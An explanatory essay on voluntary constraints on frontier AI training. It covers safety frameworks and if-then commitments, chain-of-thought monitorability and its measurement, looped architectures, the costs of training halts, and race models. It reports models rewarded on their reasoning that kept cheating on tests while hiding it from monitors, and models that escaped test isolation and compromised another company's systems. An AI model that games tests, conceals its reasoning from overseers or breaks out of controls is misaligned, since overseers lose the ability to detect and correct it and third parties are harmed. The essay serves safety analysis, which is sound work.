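# Maintaining predefined safety constraints on AI training as capabilities grow

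## What is a predefined constraint on AI training?

A predefined constraint on AI training is a limit on how a developer may train a model, stated before the developer knows what it will have to give up to keep it. Some constraints rule out a technique. Others require the developer to stop training when a model can do something dangerous and the safeguards against it are not ready. Anthropic published the first set of such promises in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. Each company put its promises in a safety framework, which is its published policy on severe risks. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Companies began adopting these frameworks voluntarily, and they can usually change the rules they wrote themselves.

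### How developers train a model

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer feeds a neural network billions or trillions of examples, many of them text, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the network's internal connections (its weights) when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but still needs refinement.

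Reinforcement learning comes later. The model attempts tasks, and the developer's software rewards the outputs the model should produce more often and penalises the others. Sometimes the reward reflects human preferences. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, so the developer can run enormous numbers of attempts without human review. Recent gains in ability have come increasingly from this stage and from letting models compute for longer during use. A rule restricting reinforcement learning therefore limits a stage of training that developers especially want to expand.

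Reward strengthens whatever helps to earn it, including habits the developer never intended. This effect, called optimization pressure, can change parts of the model's behaviour that the developer does not score. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from the main AI companies and several safety organisations, gives an example. If a developer rewards only the final answer, and rewards it for looking good to people, the reasoning before it may also start to look good, whether or not it is, because the same weights produce both.

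### Reasoning on and off the page

The reasoning in question is the chain of thought, the text a model writes before it answers or acts. Nearly all leading models are transformers, a type of network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, data passes up through a stack of layers. The upper layers' results can reach the lower layers only through the token the model has just written, which becomes part of the input to the next pass. A long problem needs many steps that build on one another, so the model has to write some of them down and read them back, using the chain of thought as working memory.

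People can usually follow a model's written reasoning because pretraining on human writing strongly inclines the model to use words in their ordinary senses. An overseer, human or automated, can therefore read the reasoning and look for signs of bad intent. A model's monitorability is how well this kind of oversight works when applied to its reasoning and actions together. Korbak and colleagues caution that the written reasoning is incomplete and that some harmful actions may need little reasoning.

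Every pass through the layers also involves calculation that doesn't appear in the model's written output. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposed a way to measure how much of this calculation a design allows. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of calculations, each depending on the one before, that a model can run between two points a person can read. To compute it, the three Google DeepMind researchers broke a network down into elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and counted the operations along the longest path. Strictly, the definition refers to the shallowest circuit of manageable size that does the same job as the network. Nobody can find that circuit in practice, so their figures are upper bounds.

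For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the bound on the longest unseen chain of steps is 11,322 + 20 · log₂ *T*, where *T* is the number of tokens. At the model's maximum length, that comes to 11,662. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps to the bound. In general, a transformer with *L* layers and internal vectors of size *D* has a depth that grows no faster than *L*(log *T* + log *D*). If the transformer's way of looking back over earlier text is replaced with a hidden state that the network updates at each token, the bound becomes (*L* + *T*) log *D*. This bound grows linearly with the length of the text, so every further token can extend the chain of reasoning that nobody reads.

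Two other designs matter more for current disputes. A model can feed its internal numbers back to itself in place of words, which forum posts such as *What is neuralese?* call neuralese. Or it can have recurrent depth, passing data through the same layers several times before producing the next token. By the same way of counting, four passes through a stack of layers allow roughly the same unseen depth as one pass through a stack four times as tall. Raschka (2026), discussing reports that OpenAI's Astra model works like this, pointed out that looping does not by itself suppress written reasoning, and that building a larger model also hides more computation. That seems right, and it makes a rule harder to draft, because the difference between an ordinary transformer and a looped one is partly a matter of degree.

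### Three kinds of rule

A method rule forbids or requires a particular training technique or model architecture. For example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested that developers may want to avoid recurrent architectures to keep reasoning readable. Their proposal binds no company. Method rules are appealing because an assessor who can see the design can check compliance before training begins. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues at Redwood Research made such checks more practical in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), which sets a standard for what counts as a readable point in the computation. Their measure, NLS depth, depends only on the architecture, the training recipe and how the developer will run the model, and ordinary reinforcement learning does not change it. A developer could promise to stay under a given NLS depth without naming any forbidden architecture.

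A result rule requires the finished model to pass a stated test but lets the developer choose the training technique. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy outlined one. For its higher safety levels, Anthropic expected to ask for "demonstrated inability to elicit catastrophic risks during red-teaming", in which a dedicated team tries to get dangerous behaviour out of the model. The policy contrasted this with a promise merely to carry out the red-teaming, so the developer would have to show that the team had tried and failed.

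A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has a Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, describes a model at this level as one that, with the right tools and access, can find and work out how to exploit unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems, with no person guiding each step. Crossing the threshold brings other obligations into force, which may be method rules or result rules, but it does not show that anyone trained the model badly.

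The same worry can lead to all three kinds of constraint. A developer concerned about hidden reasoning could forbid looped layers altogether. It could allow them if a monitor still catches a set share of planted misbehaviour in the finished model. Or it could promise to add safeguards once a model can solve problems of a certain difficulty without writing out its reasoning. These promises would apply at different times, and a developer could keep one while breaking another.

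### Limits on training and limits on release

Many of the best-known promises concern release, not training. The version of OpenAI's framework that METR surveyed covered both. It required adequate safeguards before the company deployed a model at the High level, and required them during development too for a model at the Critical level, whatever the company planned to do with it afterwards. Of the twelve frameworks surveyed, nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development, but only six did both. Amazon, xAI and the Korean company Naver set conditions only for halting deployment, while Nvidia and the coding company Magic set them only for halting development.

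The word "release" is ambiguous, because a company can use a model for its own projects long before customers have access to it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) therefore separates controls during research, internal deployment and external deployment.

A limit on release cannot prevent harm that happens before release. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how, in 2026, models undergoing internal cybersecurity tests got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems belonging to another company, Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI limited training itself by pausing its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

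The guidelines in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the following month, go further and call for structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) reported in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, that training also pauses automatically if staff do not acknowledge a priority alert in time, and that each senior reviewer can veto a run. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it announced them.

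### The if-then commitment

Most safety frameworks share the logic of the if-then commitment, which Holden Karnofsky (2024) described in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment. If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay deployment or development if it needs time to prepare them. Karnofsky helped develop the idea with METR in 2023.

Karnofsky's main example of an if-then commitment concerned weapons of mass destruction. The "if" is a tripwire capability, reached when the model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky suggested that the person might have a college education, six months and about $50,000, but no relevant expertise, and that a substantial chance might mean more than 10 percent. The "then" is that the developer may deploy the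 model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store its weights only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot meet those conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it. Karnofsky reasoned that such a developer would probably have to pause development when the warning signs appear, before the model reaches the tripwire. Anthropic's 2023 policy contained a similar pledge to pause.

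It is hard to tell when a model is close to the tripwire. The ideal experiment would have novices try to build the weapon with the model's help, but nobody is going to run it. Evaluators mostly use easier and safer substitutes, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on these easier tasks is probably still some way from the tripwire, but a good score is much weaker evidence that it is close. Developers therefore leave a margin. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better methods) and aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, so that training could continue during the tests. These figures make sense only if ability rises fairly smoothly with compute.

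Karnofsky also thought early voluntary commitments could include an escape clause, under which a developer might stop complying if someone outside the system was close to building a more capable model. A competitor clause lets a developer lower its safeguards because a rival has lower ones. Without such a clause, careful companies that follow a rule may fall behind careless ones that don't. But the clause also makes the promise depend, from the start, on what other companies do.

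### Why decide early, and why not

A method rule adopted before a developer has chosen a design only removes an option, but one adopted after pretraining may force the developer to discard a model on which it has spent months and hundreds of millions of dollars. Some precautions have to be completed before pretraining starts. For example, Karnofsky noted that a developer that wants to keep weapons-related material out of a model by removing it from the training data has to do so before the run, because repeating the run would be so expensive.

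Agreeing on a constraint is also easier early on, when nobody has a finished model to defend. People who expect dangerous capabilities next year and people who never expect them can accept the same if-then commitment, since the sceptics believe it will require little of them beyond some testing. Once a model exists, everyone can see who will lose by the rule, and those people may include the ones deciding whether the rule still makes sense.

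The best reason, in the case of readable reasoning, is that the damage may be hard to see. If optimization pressure has taught a model to write reasoning that only looks harmless, staff who read it will see nothing wrong. Korbak and colleagues suggested that a developer could return to an earlier saved version of a model whose monitorability had declined, but the developer has to notice the decline first. They conceded that how much pressure it takes to cause such damage was poorly understood.

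That concession also supports the other side, because whoever writes a rule early writes it when they know least. Karnofsky warned that many of the evaluations and safeguards of 2024 could look ill-conceived within a year or two. One example of an early rule is that developers should never train the chain of thought directly. The case for it in 2025 was that such training might make the reasoning less honest. Even then, Korbak and colleagues warned that firm commitments to protect the chain of thought in its current form could block better safety methods. In October 2026, the experiments in *Monitorability Is Trainable* gave that warning some support. Training a model specifically to keep its reasoning informative improved monitorability across several settings. A developer that had ruled out all such training could not have used the method, so a sensible rule can end up obstructing the monitoring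 it was meant to protect. The result does not yet justify dropping the rule, since nobody has established how well the gains survive further training or a model that adapts to avoid detection.

One answer is to start with modest rules and revise them. OpenAI has urged governments to set safeguards that have consensus now, "strengthening rules as capabilities evolve". Few people who worry about AI risk would object to making rules stricter. Relaxing a rule is harder to judge, because the developer asking for it usually stands to gain but may still have good reasons. The pressure to relax rules will be greatest in a capability ramp, when models improve so fast that a short delay or a small handicap puts a developer far behind. Can a developer keep a predefined constraint under those conditions? And what should count as a good enough reason to relax one?

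## What do training constraints protect, and what do they cost?

Judging a reason for relaxing a constraint requires some estimate of what the constraint protects and what the developer gives up by keeping it. The rule about training methods that researchers have studied most closely is that a developer should not reward or penalise a model for what it writes in its chain of thought. The developer can still reward the final answer, and staff and monitoring software can read the reasoning as long as their assessments of it don't affect the reward.

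### What readable reasoning gives an overseer

A monitor is usually a second AI model that reviews the first one's actions and written reasoning. According to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), effective monitoring can detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies, and then trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review. Actions alone are often ambiguous. If a model's program passes every test, the program may be good, or the model may have tampered with the tests. The written reasoning often shows which is true, because the model has written down what it is about to do.

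The rule goes back to experiments at OpenAI that Baker, Huizinga and colleagues described in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). While OpenAI was training what was then its most advanced model, a monitor that could read the model's reasoning caught 95 percent of two common kinds of cheating on programming tasks, while one that saw only its actions caught 60 percent. In a separate experiment on a less advanced model, the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. A little of this training improved the model, but after more of it, the model still cheated and its reasoning no longer revealed the cheating.

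The first experiment used GPT-4o to monitor a stronger model. That is encouraging for anyone who expects to oversee models more capable than the overseer, and it explains why researchers were so keen to protect the written reasoning.

### How training on the reasoning can spoil it

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the score for the final answer also makes the reasoning before it more or less likely to recur. Reasoning persists if it helps produce good answers, whether or not it looks good. Korbak and colleagues compared this reasoning to the numbers inside the network, which developers also leave unsupervised. Both can contain things that training discourages in the final answer, such as an intention to misbehave.

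Suppose the developer now subtracts a penalty whenever a monitor finds such an intention in the reasoning. In a made-up example, an honest attempt at a hard programming task succeeds 30 percent of the time, so it scores 0.3 points on average. Cheating always passes the tests and scores 1 point, but a 1-point penalty for mentioning it in the reasoning brings the score down to 0. Honest work now scores higher than open cheating, as the developer wanted, but cheating that the reasoning doesn't mention still scores the full point. The penalty depends only on the text, so a model can avoid it either by giving up cheating or by no longer writing about it.

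This may also explain why OpenAI's experiment started well. Early on, a model that cheats usually mentions it, so the penalty mostly pushes the model towards honest work. Once the model has by chance cheated a few times without mentioning it, the reward strengthens that habit. The developer is then worse off, because the cheating continues and the monitor no longer finds it.

The damage from this kind of training varies. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI tried to spoil the reasoning of a model about the size of the company's o4-mini. Rewarding uninformative reasoning in general made the model much harder to monitor. When they penalised it only for mentioning three particular topics, they saw a decline on only one of their 13 evaluations. They suspected that the effect was small because those topics seldom came up in training, and they ran few variations.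 Still, the result suggests that accidentally applying some narrow pressure doesn't necessarily ruin the whole chain of thought.

Baker and colleagues discuss several reasons developers have to train on the reasoning anyway. A company that shows the reasoning to customers has to keep harmful material out of it, the training might produce a better-behaved model, and shorter reasoning takes less compute to generate. A company can easily avoid the first problem by having another model write a summary for customers and leaving the original reasoning alone.

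The possible improvement in behaviour is harder to give up, and so is the kind of training that raised monitorability in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. Baker and colleagues expected no easy way to avoid the expense of long reasoning, and warned that developers might have to accept a slightly weaker model or higher running costs, which they called a monitorability tax.

### Measuring what the rule protects

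A developer needs to measure monitorability to judge whether the tax is worth accepting. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to grade the reasoning text on legibility, meaning whether a person can follow it, and coverage, meaning whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. Several leading models scored high on difficult benchmarks. But the Google DeepMind researchers measured how models write by default, and they warned that a model trying to avoid detection would need a different test.

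OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a summary of the work by Guan and colleagues, describes a more direct approach, which tests whether a monitor given a model's reasoning can predict something about the model's behaviour. The 13 evaluations use three designs and cover 24 environments.

In an intervention evaluation, researchers change one thing about a task and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the model. Guan and colleagues gave a multiple-choice example in which a guessing model picks a certain option 25 percent of the time without a hint and 85 percent of the time with a hint pointing to it. The hint therefore accounts for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or about 71 percent of the cases in which the model chose the hinted answer. A monitor gets full marks for detection if it flags the hint's influence in at least that share of those cases.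 This scoring doesn't require knowing what happened inside the model in any particular case.

A process evaluation uses problems that have only a few valid solutions. Human experts list the theorems each solution needs, and the monitor has to find one of these sets of theorems in the reasoning behind a correct answer. An outcome-property evaluation uses tasks where the result reveals the model's behaviour. If a programming task is impossible and the model's code passes the tests anyway, the model must have cheated, and the researchers check whether the monitor detected the cheating.

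For most of these evaluations the score is

monitorability = true positive rate × true negative rate.

The score is the true positive rate, the share of misbehavior the monitor catches, multiplied by the true negative rate, the share of harmless cases it doesn't flag. A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0 because its true negative rate is 0. If both rates are 99 percent, the score is about 0.98. Guan and colleagues preferred this to plain accuracy because models misbehave at different rates. A monitor that never flagged anything would look very accurate on a model that rarely cheated.

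Most leading models were fairly monitorable, and longer reasoning generally made them more so. Monitors that saw only actions and final answers did much worse than monitors that could read the reasoning. In two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, for the models o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, average monitorability rose early and then stayed roughly level, apart from a noticeable dip in the middle of the Codex run. So in late 2025 the rule had a good deal of monitorability to protect, and large amounts of training on final answers had not yet destroyed it. As OpenAI acknowledged, two runs are weak evidence for a broader conclusion.

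### The monitorability tax

The same project showed that the tax, previously just a warning, is a choice developers can make. Guan and colleagues trained a family of models, the largest of which used about a hundred times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. They gave every model reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and programming problems, ran each one at several levels of reasoning effort, and compared monitorability between models that performed equally well.

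A large model that reasons briefly can often match a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model is easier to monitor because it writes out more of its reasoning, but it needs more computation in total. OpenAI calls this extra computation a "monitorability tax". It also uses the term for the small loss of ability a developer accepts by spending that computation on a smaller model instead of letting the larger one think for longer.

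A hypothetical model that is a tenth the size of another but writes 15 times as many tokens would use about 1.5 times as much computation per answer, because the computation needed for each token is roughly proportional to the number of weights the model uses. If the smaller model produced each token three times as fast, the customer would still wait five times as long. OpenAI left waiting time out of its comparison, but it could easily be the larger part of the tax for a product that people use interactively.

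The experiment has other limitations. The researchers trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was noticeably off the trend, perhaps by chance. They also tested ability on the same kinds of problem they used in training. A smaller model might fall further behind on unfamiliar problems, which would make the real tax higher.

A developer can reduce the tax by generating extra reasoning only when it is needed. Guan and colleagues asked a model follow-up questions after it had answered, such as whether it had made meaningful use of a hint, and gave the monitor the new reasoning along with the old. Monitors did better, especially where the original reasoning was short. If this preliminary result holds up, a developer could run a large model with little reasoning most of the time and ask for more when an answer looks suspicious.

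### Keeping the rule while its benefit shrinks

Korbak and colleagues identified four threats to readable reasoning, and a rule against training on the reasoning guards against only one of them. A developer can follow the rule and still lose readable reasoning to the other three. Heavy reinforcement learning on answers could make a model's language drift away from readable English. Pressure on the final answer can spill over into the reasoning. New architectures could let models do more of their thinking without words.

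It can also lose some of it just by building a better base model. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, links the ability to reason without writing to a low perplexity, the standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the *i*-th token of a text with *N* tokens, its perplexity is

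exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

Pretraining lowers a model's perplexity, which measures its average uncertainty about the next token. A perplexity of 8 is equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Wang and colleagues found that base models with lower perplexity could solve more problems without writing any reasoning, and that some architecture changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could also give a model more control over how it writes its reasoning. The researchers called measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concluded that models "will become harder to monitor" through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

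In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, the forum writer draganover (2026) gathered further evidence for the link between perplexity and monitorability and urged all the leading companies to publish their own figures. A correlation across models can't establish that perplexity is the cause, since better models differ in many ways at once. But if the correlation persists, the cause may matter little to a developer deciding what to promise.

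Tests of finished models also suggest that monitorability is declining. In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening. The full study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), added that some were weakening faster than the institute had expected. OpenAI's documentation for Astra, quoted in the forum post *astra is hard to monitor*, also reports lower monitorability than in earlier models.

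The decline alone doesn't show that the rule is no longer worth keeping. That depends on how much worse monitoring would get without the rule, and a model that writes down less of its reasoning may still write down the part an overseer most needs. The decline does weaken the case for relying on the rule by itself. To guarantee readable reasoning, a developer would have to limit how good its base models become, or at least which architectures it builds, and those limits would be a far greater sacrifice than leaving the chain of thought out of the reward.

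### How a looped transformer works

The architecture at the centre of this argument is recurrent depth, which OpenAI reportedly uses in Astra. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model from July 2026, is a simple example. It has 22 layers, and it produces each token as follows:

1. The model turns the tokens written so far into lists of numbers.
2. These numbers pass up through the 22 layers. Each layer combines information from earlier in the text and transforms the result.
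3. An ordinary transformer would now choose its next token. The looped model instead sends the output of layer 22 back to layer 1 and runs all 22 layers again with the same weights.
4. After the second pass, the model chooses a token, adds it to the text and starts again.

The second pass computes something different from the first because it starts from the first pass's output. The model performs 44 layers of computation while storing weights for only 22. Other designs vary the number of passes from token to token, or let whoever runs the model choose it.

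Looping saves memory because the developer has fewer weights to store, but 44 layer passes take about as much computation whether or not the weights repeat. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) points out that every extra loop adds computation in training, in reading the prompt, in writing the answer and in reinforcement learning. The paper also describes ways to reduce this computation. With enough loops, the model's internal values tend to change little from one pass to the next, so a developer can skip some of the work of tracing errors back through every pass. In models of up to 1.6 billion weights, one such shortcut made reinforcement learning updates twice as fast.

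The saving in computation appears when researchers compare a looped model with an ordinary one on the same budget. In September 2026, researchers tested a looped design called SMELT, which runs the middle half of the layers twice and makes the layers narrower to offset the extra computation. It also adds specialised sub-networks, only some of which are active for any one token, to bring the total number of weights back up. The researchers estimated that the looped version needed between 6.8 and 18 percent less training compute to predict text equally well. One likely reason is that weights and calculation support different abilities. In earlier experiments, looping barely changed how many facts a model could memorise, but it improved performance on multi-step mathematics problems. A developer that mainly needs better reasoning can therefore get it without more storage.

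Looping a model's layers lets results from the upper layers return to the lower ones without passing through the written text, so the model does less of its reasoning in words.

If a problem takes 880 sequential steps and each layer can do one, a model that runs its 22 layers once per token needs 40 tokens, so it must pass on intermediate results in writing at least 39 times. Running the layers twice per token reduces the minimum to 20 tokens and 19 written results, and running them ten times reduces it to 4 tokens and 3 written results. Real models don't divide their work this neatly, and they usually write much more than the minimum. But the minimum matters to an overseer because the model can't solve the problem without writing that much.

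A small looped model with 7 million weights, described in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026), solved 97.9 percent of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles and kept improving beyond 20,000 effective steps of looping. A person would need pages of notes for such a puzzle. Sudoku is a narrow task, so this success doesn't mean that a large language model could plan a cyberattack in the same way, but it is evidence that long reasoning doesn't have to leave a long written record.

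If the operator of a finished model can increase the number of loops, a limit on unseen reasoning has to cover how the developer runs the model, as the NLS depth measure does.

Whether a looped model writes less depends on its training. In a related design, researchers fed a one-billion-weight model's final internal numbers into its next step, and its reasoning on a mathematics test became shorter with no loss of accuracy. The effect disappeared after they trained the model to follow instructions. A model may keep writing out its reasoning after it no longer needs to, but Korbak and colleagues considered that tendency a weaker basis for oversight than an actual need to write the reasoning out.

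### What a halt or a handicap costs

So far, training constraints have required more computation, added waiting time and reduced models' abilities. A developer in a race will want to know how far behind a constraint would leave it, and can estimate this roughly with a little arithmetic.

A halt in training gives the developer time to repair its safeguards before it produces a more capable model. METR measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, where length is how long a task would take a skilled person. In November 2026 METR estimated that this length was doubling every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. If a developer stops for *d* days and a rival keeps going, the rival's task length ends up ahead by a factor of 2^(*d*/110). For a halt of 11 days, about as long as OpenAI's pause that September, the factor is 2^0.1, or 1.07. A developer whose next model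 would have managed 20-hour tasks would instead have one that manages tasks of about 18 hours and 40 minutes, which is about 7 percent shorter.

This calculation assumes that progress stops completely during the halt and then resumes at the old rate. Both assumptions are doubtful. Staff can prepare data and design experiments while training is paused, which would reduce the lost progress. But if a company's best models help to build the next ones, a small gap could widen over time. The calculation also assumes that task length is what matters, although customers may care more about price or reliability.

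How much ground a developer loses by halting depends heavily on how fast its rivals are advancing. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* cites METR's old estimate that task length doubled every seven months. At that rate, a rival's task length would have grown by less than 4 percent during an 11-day halt. The post put the newer pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, and predicted that it would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet. Losses compound over longer halts, so at the newer pace the rival's task length would be 78 percent greater after three months and more than three times as great after six.

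A method rule, by contrast, lets training continue but may increase the compute that every run needs. Suppose a permitted method needs 25 percent more compute than a forbidden one to produce an equally good model, and every developer's compute doubles every nine months. A developer that follows the rule then reaches each level of ability about 2.9 months (9 × log₂ 1.25) later than an otherwise equal developer that doesn't, because its compute must first grow by another 25 percent. The same formula gives the delay for other compute requirements.

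| Extra compute the rule requires | Delay if compute doubles every nine months |
|---|---|
| 7 percent | 0.9 months |
| 22 percent | 2.6 months |
| 25 percent | 2.9 months |
| 100 percent (twice as much) | 9 months |
| 900 percent (ten times as much) | 30 months |

The 7 and 22 percent rows correspond to the SMELT estimates. If looping saves 6.8 to 18 percent of training compute, a developer that gives it up needs 7 to 22 percent more. A ban on looped layers would then delay the developer by between one and two and a half months. A ban on neuralese might cause a much longer delay or none, since nobody has built a leading model that uses it. In an informal poll of people who work on technical AI safety, the median guess was that neuralese would be ten times as efficient by the time AI reaches human level, but the guesses varied enormously.

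These estimates of the delay are probably too high, because they count only growth in compute. Better algorithms also get more out of each unit of compute, and a developer that keeps the rule can still use most of them. If algorithms doubled the value of compute every nine months, in addition to the growth in compute, the delay from a 25 percent handicap would fall to about 1.4 months. But the handicap could also grow. A design that saves 10 percent of compute today may save 50 percent after researchers have worked on it for a few years, and a developer that ruled it out would have no experience with it.

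On the simpler assumption, a 25 percent handicap delays a developer by 2.9 months, as much as eight separate 11-day halts. The handicap is much less conspicuous, since no training stops and no one has to announce anything. A company four months ahead of its nearest rival could accept either delay and stay in front, while a company that is only level with its rivals would fall behind at once.

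## Why might a developer drop a rule it wants to keep?

A developer that is about as advanced as its rivals has an obvious motive for dropping a burdensome rule. It may never have meant to keep the rule, or may have learned that the rule was a mistake. Economists have also studied a more awkward case, in which the developer made its promise sincerely, its values have not changed and it has learned nothing surprising, but it still does better by breaking the promise when the time comes.

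### When the best plan stops being the best choice

This problem is called time inconsistency. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrated it with houses on a flood plain. Suppose the best outcome for society is that nobody builds there and the government saves the expense of dams. If people were sure the government would never build dams, they would stay away. But once the houses are standing, the government's best choice is to protect them, and people know this in advance. So they build the houses, and the government pays for the dams.

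In the two-period version, the government chooses policies π₁ and π₂, and the public makes decisions *x*₁ and *x*₂. People look ahead, so *x*₁ depends on the policy they expect in the second period. Everyone agrees on how to measure social welfare, *S*. By the second period *x*₁ is in the past, and a government doing its best from there chooses π₂ so that

∂*S*/∂π₂ + (∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*x*₂/∂π₂) = 0.

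A government that could bind itself in the first period would also count the effect of π₂ on what people do beforehand, which adds a term:

∂*S*/∂π₂ + (∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*x*₂/∂π₂) + (∂*x*₁/∂π₂)[∂*S*/∂*x*₁ + (∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*x*₂/∂*x*₁)] = 0.

The two conditions agree only if the expected policy doesn't affect *x*₁, or if *x*₁ doesn't affect welfare. The government can end up with the worse policy even if nobody is "stupid or evil", as Kydland and Prescott put it. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, pointed out that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, where nobody's interests conflict.

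A capability threshold can fail in the same way. Suppose a company promises to halt training at a certain level of ability unless its safeguards are ready. On a made-up scale of harm to the company, preparing the safeguards rates 2 because it takes effort from teams that would rather work on products, raising the threshold rates 6 because of the added risk, and halting rates 10. Teams that expect a halt will prepare the safeguards, because a halt would be worse for them too. Teams that expect management to raise the threshold won't bother, and when the model reaches it, raising it is the least harmful option left. The company then suffers a harm of 6. It would have suffered only 2 if its staff had believed the promise.

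Kydland and Prescott recommended rules simple enough that anyone can see when a policymaker breaks them, and institutions that make the rules slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested, for example, that new rules for economic policy take effect only after two years. At the pace METR measured in November 2026, the length of task that AI models can complete would grow about a hundredfold in that time, so few developers would accept such a delay.

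Another remedy is to make the promise hard to break. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could credibly promise not to abuse a decisive advantage in AI, distinguishes costly signals from foreclosure guarantees, which make it difficult or impossible to break the promise later. Few constraints on training provide such a guarantee, since a developer that has given up a technique can usually start another run with it.

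The theory fits AI badly in two respects. First, the government in Kydland and Prescott's model faces a public whose members are each too small to influence it, whereas a developer faces a few rivals that watch it and react. Second, a developer learns a great deal between making a promise and having to keep it. Changing course because of new evidence is not time inconsistency if the developer would have included that exception in the original rule had it thought of it.

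### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how rivals affect one another's caution. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so taking precautions reduces a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

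A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works. Here *e* stands for enmity. When it equals 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth *se*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. The team also adds ε to the chance of disaster if it wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at

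*s* = μ/(*en*),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

With five teams, an enmity of 1 and μ = 2, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. Suppose all five had promised complete safety. A team that lowered its safety by 0.01 would gain 0.005 from its better chance of winning and lose only 0.002 from the added risk. It would therefore break the promise, and so would the others. Yet every team would prefer that all five keep the promise, because each could then expect a payoff of 0.2, compared with 0.08 once they have all cut their safety to 0.4.

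What the teams know about one another also changes the risk. With the same enmity and the same μ, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0 percent | 60 percent |
| Only its own capability | 33 percent | 67 percent |
| Everyone's capability | 42 percent | 67 percent |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more to gain from cutting safety. When all teams know every team's capability, the leading team's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If *e* is 1, a lead of 0.1 leaves a 90 percent chance of disaster.

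Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than caution. At μ = 10, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 1.3 percent to 0.5 percent. In that case, only weak teams cut safety, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

Armstrong and colleagues assumed a single race with one winner, in which each team sets its safety level once and each increase in caution slows the team by the same amount. But AI companies release one model after another, and some safety work improves the product. Their analysis is most relevant to a developer that believes the next breakthrough will decide the competition permanently.

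Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, studied firms that divide limited resources between safety and speed in reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI). When the same resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises. Above a certain market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value. Commitment devices can help in only some of the environments studied.

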